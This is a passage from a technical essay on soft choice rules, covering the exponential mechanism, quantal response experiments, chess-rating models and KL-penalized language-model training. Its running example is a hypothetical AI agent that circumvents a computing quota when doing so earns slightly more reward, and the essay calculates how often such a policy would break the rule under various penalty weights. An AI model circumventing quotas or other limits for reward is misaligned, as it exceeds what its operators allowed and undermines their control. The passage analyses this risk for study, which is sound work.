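McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* proposed choosing the result at random instead, a method now called the exponential mechanism. Each result's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score divided by what amounts to a temperature. Ted's *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* illustrates this with a poll for the best science-fiction book of 2020. With one setting of the temperature, a book one vote behind the leader has half the leader's probability,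 and a book ten votes behind has about a thousandth of it.

The guarantee follows from the formula if altering one record can change any score by at most Δ. Each exponential then changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/τ), and so does the sum in the denominator. The probability of any result therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/τ). Jinshuo (2020) states the same theorem using the inverse temperature. In the book poll, if altering one ballot can change any book's total by at most one vote, it can change a book's probability by at most a factor of four.

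For the AI agent's rare actions, this privacy limit is tighter than the slope limit. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and each of the agent's utilities changes by at most 0.005. The slope limit would allow an action's probability to rise by 2.5 percentage points, from 1 percent to 3.5 percent. The privacy limit allows it to rise only by a factor of 1.105, to about 1.1 percent.

McSherry and Talwar also used the mechanism to weaken people's incentive to lie. Their main application was an auction for goods that the seller can copy without limit. A single bidder can greatly change the best price, and a slightly different price can cut revenue from its maximum to zero. If the seller chooses the price with the exponential mechanism, no bidder has much influence over it, so nobody gains much by misreporting what they would pay.

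Whoever runs such an auction sets the temperature, and a program draws the price from the resulting distribution, so the limit holds by construction. An agent that has learned its policy in training may have no such built-in step. The limit then applies only if the agent's choices follow the softmax formula, and its strength depends on a temperature that perhaps nobody has measured. Lecture notes from Boston University also show that the limit weakens as more records change. The permitted factor is squared for two altered records and raised to the tenth power for ten.

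## Quantal response models and how people respond to payoff differences

How well a soft choice rule limits the effect of small gains depends on the temperature. Economists have estimated temperatures for people, mostly from laboratory games played for money. They usually report the precision, λ, which is one divided by the temperature. Their quantal response models grew out of psychology experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds. According to Goeree and colleagues, people's answers tended to follow the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small.

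### Responding to other people's mistakes

In a game, the value of an option depends on what the other players do. Game theorists usually predict play with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best replies with choice probabilities that depend smoothly on expected payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs depend on how the others actually play, including their mistakes. The equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that if every player responds to the equilibrium probabilities, the same probabilities result.

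Goeree and colleagues give an example in which the probability of choosing each option is proportional to its payoff. Two people each choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 gets crowded, so it pays 5/3 minus the probability that the other person goes there.

Suppose Ann expects Bob to choose location 1 half the time. Location 1 is then worth 7/6 to her, and she goes there with probability 0.70. But Bob is in the same position. If Ann expects him to go there with probability 0.70, location 1 is worth only 0.97 to her, and her own probability falls to 0.66. After a few more rounds, both probabilities settle at two-thirds. Location 1 then pays 1, twice as much as location 2, so each person goes there twice as often as to location 2, as the other expected. In the Nash equilibrium, both would always choose location 1, because it pays 2/3, more than location 2, even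 when the other person is certain to be there.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists. With the logit rule, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and in all but exceptional cases this limit selects one of them.

In this example, crowding dampens people's response to a payoff change. If location 1 becomes more attractive, more people go there, which makes it less attractive. In other games, people's responses to one another amplify the effect of a payoff change.

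### Quadrupling the payoffs

If precision is a fixed trait of a person, larger stakes should make choices more accurate. At a precision of 1, a person facing a payoff gap of 0.5 picks the better of two options 62 percent of the time. Multiplying all the payoffs by four widens the gap to 2 and raises that figure to 88 percent.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested how payoff size affects behavior in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2 × 2 Games with Unique Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. They ran eight sessions with 12 Caltech students in each, using four games with 50 rounds per game. Each game has two players with two options each, and resembles a penalty kick, in which the kicker wants to avoid the goalkeeper's side and the goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomize, and each one's probabilities make the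 other indifferent between their two options. Multiplying a player's payoffs by four leaves that player indifferent at the same probabilities, so the Nash prediction doesn't change, but the logit prediction does if precision stays fixed.

Game B was Game A with one player's payoffs multiplied by four, and Game C was Game A with both players' payoffs multiplied by four. The logit model predicted four effects of these payoff differences on play, but none was statistically significant. Precision, estimated separately for each game, was 5.38 in Game A, 0.75 in Game B and 1.97 in Game C.

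If precision were fixed, the estimate would have been the same each time. If people instead judge a payoff gap relative to the stakes, quadrupling every payoff would leave behaviour unchanged, and the estimated precision would fall to a quarter of 5.38, or about 1.35. The estimate for Game C is much closer to 1.35 than to 5.38. Game B doesn't fit this account. With one player's payoffs raised, its precision should lie between those two numbers, but the estimate is well below both.

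A cruder model fitted three of the four games better than the logit model. In that model, people usually play the Nash equilibrium and otherwise choose at random, at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on how much payoff a mistake loses. This resembles epsilon-greedy choice. The logit model fitted worse partly because it required both players to have the same precision. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) report in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed letting each player have a different precision.

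Other experiments also count against a fixed precision. Haile and colleagues cite a study of auctions by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that formally rejected the hypothesis that one distribution of errors could account for all the treatments. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games and suggested that the errors grow with the scale of the payoffs, as did Cason and Reynolds.

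Large enough stakes do have some effect on choices. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing sum and end the game, or to pass. If both care only about money and reason backwards from the end, the first player takes immediately. In laboratory experiments with small payoffs, fewer than 10 percent of first players do. Goeree and colleagues report that people took more often when the potential payoffs were in the thousands of dollars, though taking immediately was still not the norm.

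If people judge gaps relative to the stakes, then whether a sum of money seems small depends on the stakes. Somebody might walk to another shop to save £5 on a £15 cable but not to save £5 on a £900 laptop. Someone with a fixed temperature in pounds would be equally likely to make the trip for either saving. A temperature estimated from low-stakes choices could therefore wrongly predict that people almost never make a mistake that costs £100, when they might make it quite often if thousands of pounds were at stake.

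### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, an airline loses two travelers' identical luggage and asks each traveler separately to claim compensation. It pays both the lower of the two claims, then adds a reward, R, to the payment of the traveler who claimed less and deducts R from the other's.

If both players plan to claim 200 cents, either could claim 199 instead and receive 199 + R. The same applies to any common claim above the minimum, provided R is more than one cent. As Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025) explains, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to claim the minimum, whatever the size of R. Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) found that subjects' claims converged to the Nash prediction when R was high but could be far above it when R was low.

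Smooth responses can produce this pattern. Let F(x) be the probability that the other traveller claims less than x, and f(x) the probability density of a claim at exactly x. Raising one's own claim slightly above x changes one's expected payment, per cent of increase, by

1 − F(x) − 2R f(x).

A claimant who raises the claim by a cent gains a cent if the other traveller is claiming more. If the increase moves the claim past the other traveller's, the claimant loses the reward R and pays the penalty R, a total loss of 2R. In a logit equilibrium, the proportional slope of the density of claims, f′(x)/f(x), equals the expected change in payoff per unit increase in the claim, divided by the temperature.

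Solving the equation numerically for claims between 80 and 200 cents, with an assumed temperature of 10 cents, gives the following averages.

| Reward and penalty R (cents) | Average claim in the Nash equilibrium | Average claim in the logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 181 |
| 10 | 80 | 173 |
| 20 | 80 | 151 |
| 40 | 80 | 106 |

Much of the fall comes from people responding to one another. Suppose R rises from 10 to 20 for a single traveller, while everyone else keeps claiming as before. That traveller's average claim falls from 173 to 164. If R rises for everybody, the average falls to 151, because each person expects lower claims from the others and so has a reason to claim even less. One person's response with the others held fixed is therefore less than half of the effect on the group.

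Haile and colleagues note that Capra and colleagues could explain their results across different values of R with a single distribution of errors. That is better evidence for the model than a good fit that used a different precision for each value of R.

*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, by Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, casts some doubt on the feedback. The researchers varied each player's own R and the other player's R separately. Changing only a player's own R affected claims as much as changing both did. In the logit calculation, raising the other player's R should also lower a player's claim, because the player should expect the other to claim less. This effect appeared only when the player's own R was low. People may therefore respond to one another less than the equilibrium model assumes.

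### Can the model fit anything?

Quantal response equilibrium often fits experimental data better than Nash equilibrium does, but Haile and colleagues objected that its general form can fit any data. They considered the version in which a random error that averages zero is added to each option's payoff, and people choose the option with the highest total. They proved that, in any game, any pattern of play that gives every option some chance is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of the errors. This holds even if the errors must be independent, and also if they must all have the same distribution.

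Goeree and colleagues show that people can choose a worse option more often than a better one when the options' errors have different distributions. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. The better option has no error. The worse one has an error of +2 with probability 0.8 and −8 with probability 0.2, which averages zero. People then choose the worse option 80 percent of the time, because it appears to pay 3.

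Errors that share a distribution can have the same effect if they are not independent. For example, suppose the error on the worse option is 1.5 higher than the error on the better one with probability 0.8 and 6 lower with probability 0.2, so the difference averages zero. To give both errors the same distribution, Haile and colleagues draw one uniformly from an interval and get the other by moving a fixed distance along it, returning to the start if they pass the end. People again choose the worse option 80 percent of the time.

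If the errors are unrestricted, a good fit in a single game is no evidence for a quantal response model, however many times people play that game. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs also can't infer anything about them from how often people choose each option in that game, not even which option is better.

Goeree and colleagues reply that almost every application assumes errors are both independent and identically distributed, which rules out the examples above. With two options, people in the model must then choose each option half the time when the payoffs are equal, and can't choose the worse option more often than the better one. This assumption doesn't determine the exact shape of the response curve, but it rules out half of all combinations of payoff gap and choice probability.

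Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had already proposed a narrower definition in 2005, in response to an earlier draft of the objection. Their "regular" version drops the explicit errors and imposes four conditions on the choice probabilities:

- every option has some chance;
- the probabilities vary smoothly with expected payoffs;
- raising an option's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability;
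- options with higher expected payoffs have higher probabilities.

Haile and colleagues accept that these conditions, like the assumption of independent and identical errors, make the model testable. They doubt that this standard assumption is always restrictive enough or always realistic. In one game with three options that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, the logit model predicts that people will almost never choose one option once precision passes a threshold. It otherwise allows almost any split between the other two, as long as a particular one of them is at least as likely as the other. Larger payoffs might also come with larger errors, which would violate the assumption that all errors have the same distribution.

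Accounts of what researchers normally do also differ. Goeree and colleagues say the norm is to use the same model for all the treatments in an experiment, while Haile and colleagues say researchers typically estimate a new precision for each treatment. Estimating precision separately is a serious weakness because a free choice of precision can hide a failure to predict how behaviour changes with payoffs.

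Haile and colleagues recommend testing the model by changing the game while keeping the distribution of errors fixed. The model then predicts that improving an option won't make people less likely to choose it, and that removing an option won't make them less likely to choose any of the others. The experiment with quadrupled payoffs was a test of this general kind. Its results were evidence against a fixed precision, but they didn't refute the broader idea that people choose better options more often. The objection is therefore right about the general model, but the reply is right that the usual versions can fail, and they sometimes do, most often when researchers hold one precision fixed across different stakes.

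### Practice in the centipede game

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no trend in players' precision over the 50 rounds of their games. If people became more precise with practice, small gains would influence experienced players more.

The centipede game gives a different result. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed 281 games that McKelvey and Palfrey had run with 58 students. Each student played nine or ten games and never met the same opponent twice. The first player could take 40 cents and leave the other player 10, or pass. The second player could then take 80 cents and leave 20, or pass. The amounts doubled at each decision, so at the fourth and final decision the second player could take $3.20 and leave 80 cents. If that player passed, the first player got $6.40 and the second got $1.60.

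Most games ended at the second or third decision, and they tended to end earlier as the students gained experience. Westveld and Hoff shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times to check whether this trend could be due to chance, and no shuffled order produced a trend as strong.

They then fitted a logit model in which precision could rise from game to game. When all students in a role shared the same parameters, precision grew by about 3.5 percent per game, so it was 36 percent higher in the tenth game than in the first. Passing at the last decision loses the second player $1.60, and with their average estimates, the probability of passing there falls from about 14 percent to 8 percent.

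The evidence was weaker when precision and the rate of learning could differ between students. The best estimates of the average growth in precision were still positive, but the 95 percent intervals included zero for both roles. The estimated rate of growth was positive for 22 of the 29 first players but only 13 of the 29 second players, which is what one would expect if the second players weren't learning.

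Some of those passes may not have been mistakes. Passing at the last decision costs the second player $1.60 and raises the first player's payoff by $5.60, and a generous person might do that on purpose. Generosity counts as error in the logit model, so the estimated precision would be low even for somebody who was choosing exactly what they wanted. Westveld and Hoff found that their model still didn't capture the differences between second players, and suggested adding a group of altruists.

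### Chess players

Chess provides far more data on skill. Players have Elo ratings based on the results of their games. A master has a rating of about 2200, and most grandmasters are above 2500. A strong chess program can estimate the value of every legal move. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) analysed tournament games between players whose ratings were close to round numbers from 1600 to 2700. They used the program Rybka 3 to evaluate at least 5,000 positions for each rating level.

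Their model is smooth but isn't a softmax. It first converts δ, the difference in value between a move and the best move, into a number y between 0 and 1:

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c).

If the best move has probability p₀, another move has probability p₀ raised to the power 1/y, and the probabilities of all moves add up to 1. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity. A smaller s means the player distinguishes smaller differences in value. The parameter c, consistency, determines how sharply the probability of a bad move falls as the move gets worse.

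Before fitting the model, Regan and Haworth had to rescale the differences. They expected players more than a pawn ahead to care less about small losses of value, and found that the effect extended down to level positions. To correct for it, they replaced each value v, measured in pawns, with ln(1 + v) when the player is ahead, and used a mirror-image rule when the player is behind. On this scale, a mistake that loses half a pawn counts as 0.41 in a level position but 0.13 for a player three pawns ahead.

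They speculated that people perceive differences in value in proportion to the overall advantage. This would fit the evidence that people judge payoff gaps relative to the stakes. Another possible explanation is that players want to win, and half a pawn probably changes the chance of winning much less when one side is already three pawns ahead, so ignoring it in that case might be sensible.

Stronger players had better values of both parameters. Regan and Haworth smoothed the estimates of c across ratings and got these results for games from 2006 to 2009.

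| Elo rating | Sensitivity s | Consistency c | Agreement with the program's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% |
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% |

The formula allows a comparison of how weaker and stronger players respond to the same gap. Imagine a position with only two legal moves. The better move then has these probabilities:

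| Difference in scaled value | Player rated 1600 | Player rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 69% |
| 1 | 82% | 93% |

Skill cuts the rate of serious mistakes from 18 percent to 7 percent when one move is much worse, but it has almost no effect when the moves are nearly equal. Even for the world's best players, an advantage of 0.01 is far from enough to determine which move they choose.

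Because c is less than 1, the formula's curve is infinitely steep at a gap of zero, whereas softmax's slope has a limit. The program reports values only to a hundredth of a pawn, so the data can't show whether players respond that sharply to smaller gaps.

The program's evaluations aren't perfect either. At the search depth Regan and Haworth used, it played at a level of roughly 2650 to 2700, about as well as the strongest players in their sample. When a grandmaster and the program disagree, the program will sometimes be wrong, which could make the best players look less precise than they are.

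Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, used the fitted parameters to calculate how much value players at each level would lose on the same set of positions. The expected loss per move fell from 0.092 at a rating of 2200 to 0.056 at 2700. A straight line through the results reaches zero loss at a rating of about 3475. They tested the line on world championship matches since 1972, which were not in the training data and were mostly of a higher standard. The model estimated an overall rating of 2728 from the moves alone, compared with the players' actual average of 2730, weighted by number of moves. Estimates for single matches were much less accurate, with errors sometimes exceeding 100 points.

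These figures compare different people, so they don't show how much practice raises any one player's precision. Naturally precise people may also be more likely to reach a high rating. Time to think also matters. When Regan and Biswas analysed games from fast-chess events, the quality of the moves corresponded to ratings several hundred points lower. A player's precision therefore depends partly on how much effort the situation allows, as economists' theories of rational inattention suggest.

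## Policies held near a reference policy by a KL penalty

Softmax gives two nearly equal plans nearly equal chances, even if one is routine and the other is something the agent has hardly ever done. A trained system rarely starts from such even odds. For example, a language model trained on human text may already finish most computing jobs in the ordinary way and almost never look for a way around a quota. When developers train it further with rewards, they can subtract a penalty for moving away from this starting behaviour, called the reference policy. The best policy under this objective changes smoothly with small gains, as softmax does, but also keeps rare actions rare.

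### Deriving the best policy

The objective is expected utility minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

J(π) = Σ π(a) U(a) − τ Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Here π(a) is the new policy's probability of action a, and π_ref(a) is the reference policy's. Because U(a) equals τ ln exp(U(a)/τ), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −τ Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / (π_ref(a) exp(U(a)/τ))]

The expression in round brackets gives each action a positive weight. Dividing every weight by their total, Z, turns the weights into a policy:

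π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(U(a)/τ) / Z

With π* substituted, the objective becomes

J(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖π*),

where KL(π‖π*) is the divergence of π from π*. The term τ ln Z is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result this way, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity.

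Z cancels when one action's probability is divided by another's. The log-odds of circumventing are therefore

ln[π_ref(circumvent) / π_ref(permitted)] + g/τ.

The policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus g/τ, which is the log-odds softmax would give. If the reference policy is uniform, its log-odds are zero and the formula reduces to softmax.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the negative of the KL divergence as the policy's entropy plus the average of ln π_ref(a) over the actions the policy takes. An agent with a KL penalty therefore gets the entropy bonus of a softmax agent, but it also incurs a penalty of −τ ln π_ref(a) for each action. When the reference policy is non-uniform, this penalty is larger for actions that the reference rarely takes.

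### A one-in-a-million action

Suppose the reference policy circumvents the quota once in a million jobs, and circumventing is again worth 0.01 more than complying. The reference log-odds of circumventing are about −13.8. The table compares the resulting policy with softmax and gives the utility gap at which the two plans are equally likely.

| Temperature τ | P(circumvent), softmax | P(circumvent), reference of one in a million | Gap needed for even odds |
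|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a million | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 2.7 in a million | 0.138 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 2.2% | 0.0138 |
| 0.0005 | practically 100% | 99.8% | 0.0069 |

At a temperature τ of 0.1, a utility gain of 0.01 multiplies an action's odds by 1.105 under both softmax and the KL-regularized policy. But if the reference policy gives the action a probability of one in a million, the KL-regularized policy keeps it close to that, because the penalty for choosing an action this rare is 13.8τ, or 1.38, which is much larger than the gain.

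The gap needed for even odds is τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8τ. This gap grows only logarithmically as circumvention becomes rarer under the reference policy, so making circumvention a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, raises the gap by half, to 20.7τ. Dividing the temperature by ten also divides the gap by ten.

At low temperatures the policy behaves much like an exact maximizer whose tipping point has moved from zero to 13.8τ, so the reference policy protects well against gains below that point and hardly at all against gains some way above it. With τ at 0.0005, the policy circumvents 1 percent of the time when the gap is 0.0046 and 99 percent of the time when the gap is 0.0092. In the running example, where the gap is 0.01, halving the temperature from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises the rate from 2.2 percent to 99.8 percent, because the tipping point falls from 0.0138 to 0.0069.

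### Actions with zero probability

If the reference policy never takes an action, the best policy never takes it either. Giving that action any positive probability would make the KL divergence infinite, and no finite gain could offset the penalty. The formula gives the same result, because it multiplies exp(g/τ) by the action's reference probability, which is zero.

This guarantee rarely applies to unmodified language models. Dymetman notes that standard models give every possible text some probability, however tiny. At a low enough temperature, a probability of one in a million can grow to 99.8 percent. Designers who want a probability of exactly zero have to set it themselves. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider a dialogue system that must never swear. Its designers could set the probability of every response containing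 a swear word to zero and rescale the rest, which would keep their relative frequencies. As with penalties, any unwanted response that the designers fail to recognize would still be possible.

Conversely, an action with a positive reference probability always keeps a positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents this as a proof that the penalty prevents collapse onto a single action. This is strictly true, but at a temperature of 0.0005 the permitted plan has a probability of only 0.2 percent, so the policy still breaks the quota almost every time.

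Researchers who want models to find new solutions see it as a fault that rare actions stay rare. *SAGE* (2026) calls this "low-density suppression". Training multiplies the reference probability, so an unusual but correct line of reasoning can earn a reward and still be too rare to matter. The same multiplication applies to an unusual way around a quota.

### The formula as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence: multiply the prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Korbak and colleagues showed that the KL-regularized optimum has this form. The reference policy is the prior, exp(U/τ) is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. (In language-model training, a reward score takes the place of utility.)

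The arithmetic in the running example is the same as in medical testing. Suppose one person in a million has a disease, and a positive result is about 22,000 times as likely for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. A person who tests positive still has only about a 2.2 percent chance of having the disease. A gain of 0.01 at a temperature of 0.001 multiplies the odds by the same factor, exp(10). At a temperature of 0.1, the factor is only 1.105, which raises a one-in-a-million probability to about 1.1 in a million.

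A language model trained only to maximize reward should end up producing the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argued that nobody wants such a model, and that the KL penalty works because it trains the model to match a target distribution instead of searching for the best text. As evidence, they cited other training methods that match a target distribution without maximizing any reward and also work well.

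The analogy is limited because developers choose the strength of the evidence by setting τ, which they couldn't do in ordinary Bayesian updating. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest. Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings. It also didn't explain why reward had risen roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one set of experiments.

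### Whole responses and single tokens

Korbak and colleagues' formula covers whole responses, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for the whole course of an agent's task. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The "one in a million" is the combined probability of all responses that circumvent the quota, each of which is a long sequence of token choices.

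The KL divergence of a trained model's responses from the reference model's equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that the trained model writes. Penalties at each token can therefore add up to the penalty on the whole response. But whether training reaches the optimum for whole responses depends on whether it counts later penalties when it updates the earlier tokens that led to them.

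Suppose circumvention takes six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance under the reference policy, and any other choice leads back to the permitted plan. The gain of 0.01 comes only after all six. At a temperature of 0.001, the whole-response optimum has these probabilities for each step, given that the agent has taken the earlier ones:

| Step | Reference policy | Whole-response optimum | Each step charged only for its own departure |
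|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.9% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 10% | 26.2% | 99.96% |
| 3 | 10% | 71.9% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 10% | 96.1% | 99.96% |
| 5 | 10% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 6 | 10% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| All six | one in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The last column comes from a rule that counts the eventual gain at each step but ignores the penalties that later steps will incur. Taking a step with near certainty incurs a penalty of about τ ln 10, or 0.0023. This is less than the gain of 0.01, so the rule favors every step, even though the six penalties total 0.0138, which is more than the gain. Ignoring the later penalties raises the probability of circumvention from 2.2 percent to 99.8 percent at the same nominal penalty weight.

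*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO, a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The modified method counts the KL penalties on later tokens when it assigns credit to each token.

Even under the whole-response optimum, an agent that has already taken three of the six steps will probably take the rest. The agent mostly avoids circumvention by not taking the early steps, so a test that starts it halfway through would produce a much higher completion rate than the overall 2.2 percent.

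*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a new way of responding departs from the reference by at least some fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions, its KL divergence from the reference grows at least in proportion to the length of the response. A circumvention that requires pages of unusual text therefore incurs a large penalty, but one that differs from ordinary work in a single short command may incur very little, depending on how probable that command is under the reference policy. The penalty is also weaker if training averages it over tokens but counts the reward in full. With 1,000 tokens, a stated weight of 0.1 then acts like a weight of 0.0001 on the whole response.

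### Penalty weights in language-model training

Placing real systems on this scale requires the penalty weight and the size of the reward gaps. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used weight. This figure reflects common practice, not any particular company's model. In training on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, a correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

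With a KL penalty weight of 0.001, an action with a reference probability of one in a million becomes as likely as the alternative once its expected reward is 0.0138 higher. Suppose that action is a circumventing plan that passes the checker 99 percent of the time, while the permitted plan passes 97 percent of the time. The gap in expected reward is 0.02, so the best policy circumvents 99.8 percent of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equal responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With a gap of 1, the multiplier is exp(1000), and the policy would almost always choose the higher-reward action at any reference probability large enough to measure.

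Dymetman's formulas for rewards of 0 and 1 also suggest that 0.001 is very weak. If the reference policy succeeds with probability A, the best policy succeeds with probability

A exp(1/τ) / (1 − A + A exp(1/τ)).

To reach a 90 percent success rate, the KL penalty weight should be 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds 50 percent of the time. A weight of 0.001 is a few hundred times smaller than either. Dymetman concludes that developers should state the success rate they want and calculate the weight from it, since the same weight has quite different effects on different starting models.

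Some developers train without a KL penalty. Dymetman cites work from 2025 that drops it as needlessly conservative for long reasoning, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) notes that training doesn't always include one.

All of these calculations describe the optimum, and training may stop well short of it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers rarely train models to convergence, so a model usually stays fairly close to where it began. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A model also can't learn from an action it never tries. If circumvention has a probability of one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 sampled responses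 is about 10 percent. The weak penalties in use would permit a large response to a small gain, but finding out whether a given model has responded that way requires measurement.

### The mode-collapse result

GX-Chen and colleagues studied why models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model keeps giving one good answer and stops giving others that are just as good. They argued that this loss of variety often follows from the objective, so even perfect training would produce it. Many researchers had treated it as a failure of training.

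Their derivation starts from the log-odds formula. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a small difference in reward can make one of them overwhelmingly more likely at a low penalty weight. If two responses earn equal rewards, their ratio stays exactly as it was, whatever the weight. When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two responses become equally likely only if

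difference in reward = τ × difference in log reference probability,

which is the condition that gave 13.8τ in the running example. They checked it in a small simulation with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference should switch at a weight of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

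If a circumventing plan receives the same reward as the permitted plan, lowering the penalty weight will not make it more common relative to the permitted plan. It can still become more common overall. For example, if the reference policy completes the job only 10 percent of the time, training that eliminates the failures will make both plans ten times as frequent.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either a 1 or a 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. In theory, the best policy under equal rewards keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, those runs favoured one answer more than the best policy would.

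Dymetman suggests that this kind of overshooting may occur because the model cannot represent the optimum. In his example there are 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Each token the trained policy chooses can depend only on the token immediately before it, so the policy cannot match the last token to the first directly. The ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences. At a penalty weight of 0.2, the trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of them. A policy that could use the previous two tokens, and so could represent the ideal, also collapsed at low penalty weights when training started from the reference.

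By contrast, Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, and GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty weight they tried. The objective doesn't force the policy to collapse onto one of several equally good options when they all start out reasonably common, so the paper's title is too sweeping for this case. The paper's argument is strongest where rewards differ slightly and the penalty weight is low.

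As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small bonus for good but unusual responses, just large enough to cancel their lower reference probability. With it, many runs of the number task produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. The benefit was smaller when a chat model answered creative questions. Ordinary training had barely reduced the average number of distinct answers (from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO), and the two versions of the new method raised it to 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. In a drug-design task, the method found about 4 percent more high-scoring molecules, though they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups.

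With a KL penalty weight of 0.001, a one-in-a-million response needs only 0.0138 of extra reward to become as likely as the most ordinary one. If the reward function rewarded circumvention, the method would remove the protection the reference policy gives.

### Reversing the divergence

Machine-learning papers call the divergence used so far reverse KL. It takes its weights from the new policy's probabilities, while forward KL takes them from the reference policy's. Researchers disagree about which one preserves variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL makes policies concentrate on a few answers, and recommends an approximation to forward KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration to maximizing expected reward, which it says the KL penalty only counteracts. GX-Chen and colleagues reply to the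 first paper that reverse KL has this effect when a model is too simple to match its target, and that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target under either divergence. Dymetman's three-token example suggests that this limitation may matter for real models, which can't represent every target either.

For rare actions, the choice of divergence makes a large difference even at the exact optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward-KL penalty, each action's probability is

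τ π_ref(a) / (Λ − U(a)),

where Λ is a number above the highest utility that makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is no exponential in this formula, which might suggest a gentler response to gains. In the running example at a weight of 0.001, however, the policy circumvents 90 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent under reverse KL. At a weight of 0.01 the figures are 0.1 percent and 2.7 in a million.

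Forward KL penalizes a policy mainly for rarely doing what the reference policy does often. If the agent goes from almost never circumventing to circumventing 90 percent of the time, forward KL rises by about 2.3 nats, because the permitted plan has become ten times rarer. Reverse KL rises by about 12.1 nats, because the agent now usually does something the reference policy almost never did. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023 under forward KL and 0.0121 under reverse KL, so the 0.009 gain in expected utility exceeds only the forward KL penalty.

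*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general bound that agrees with this calculation. Under a forward-KL penalty, the best action has a probability of at least 90 percent once its advantage over every other action is ten times the penalty weight, no matter how rare it was under the reference policy. Forward KL also removes the guarantee that actions with zero reference probability stay at zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can include such an action if it has the highest reward.

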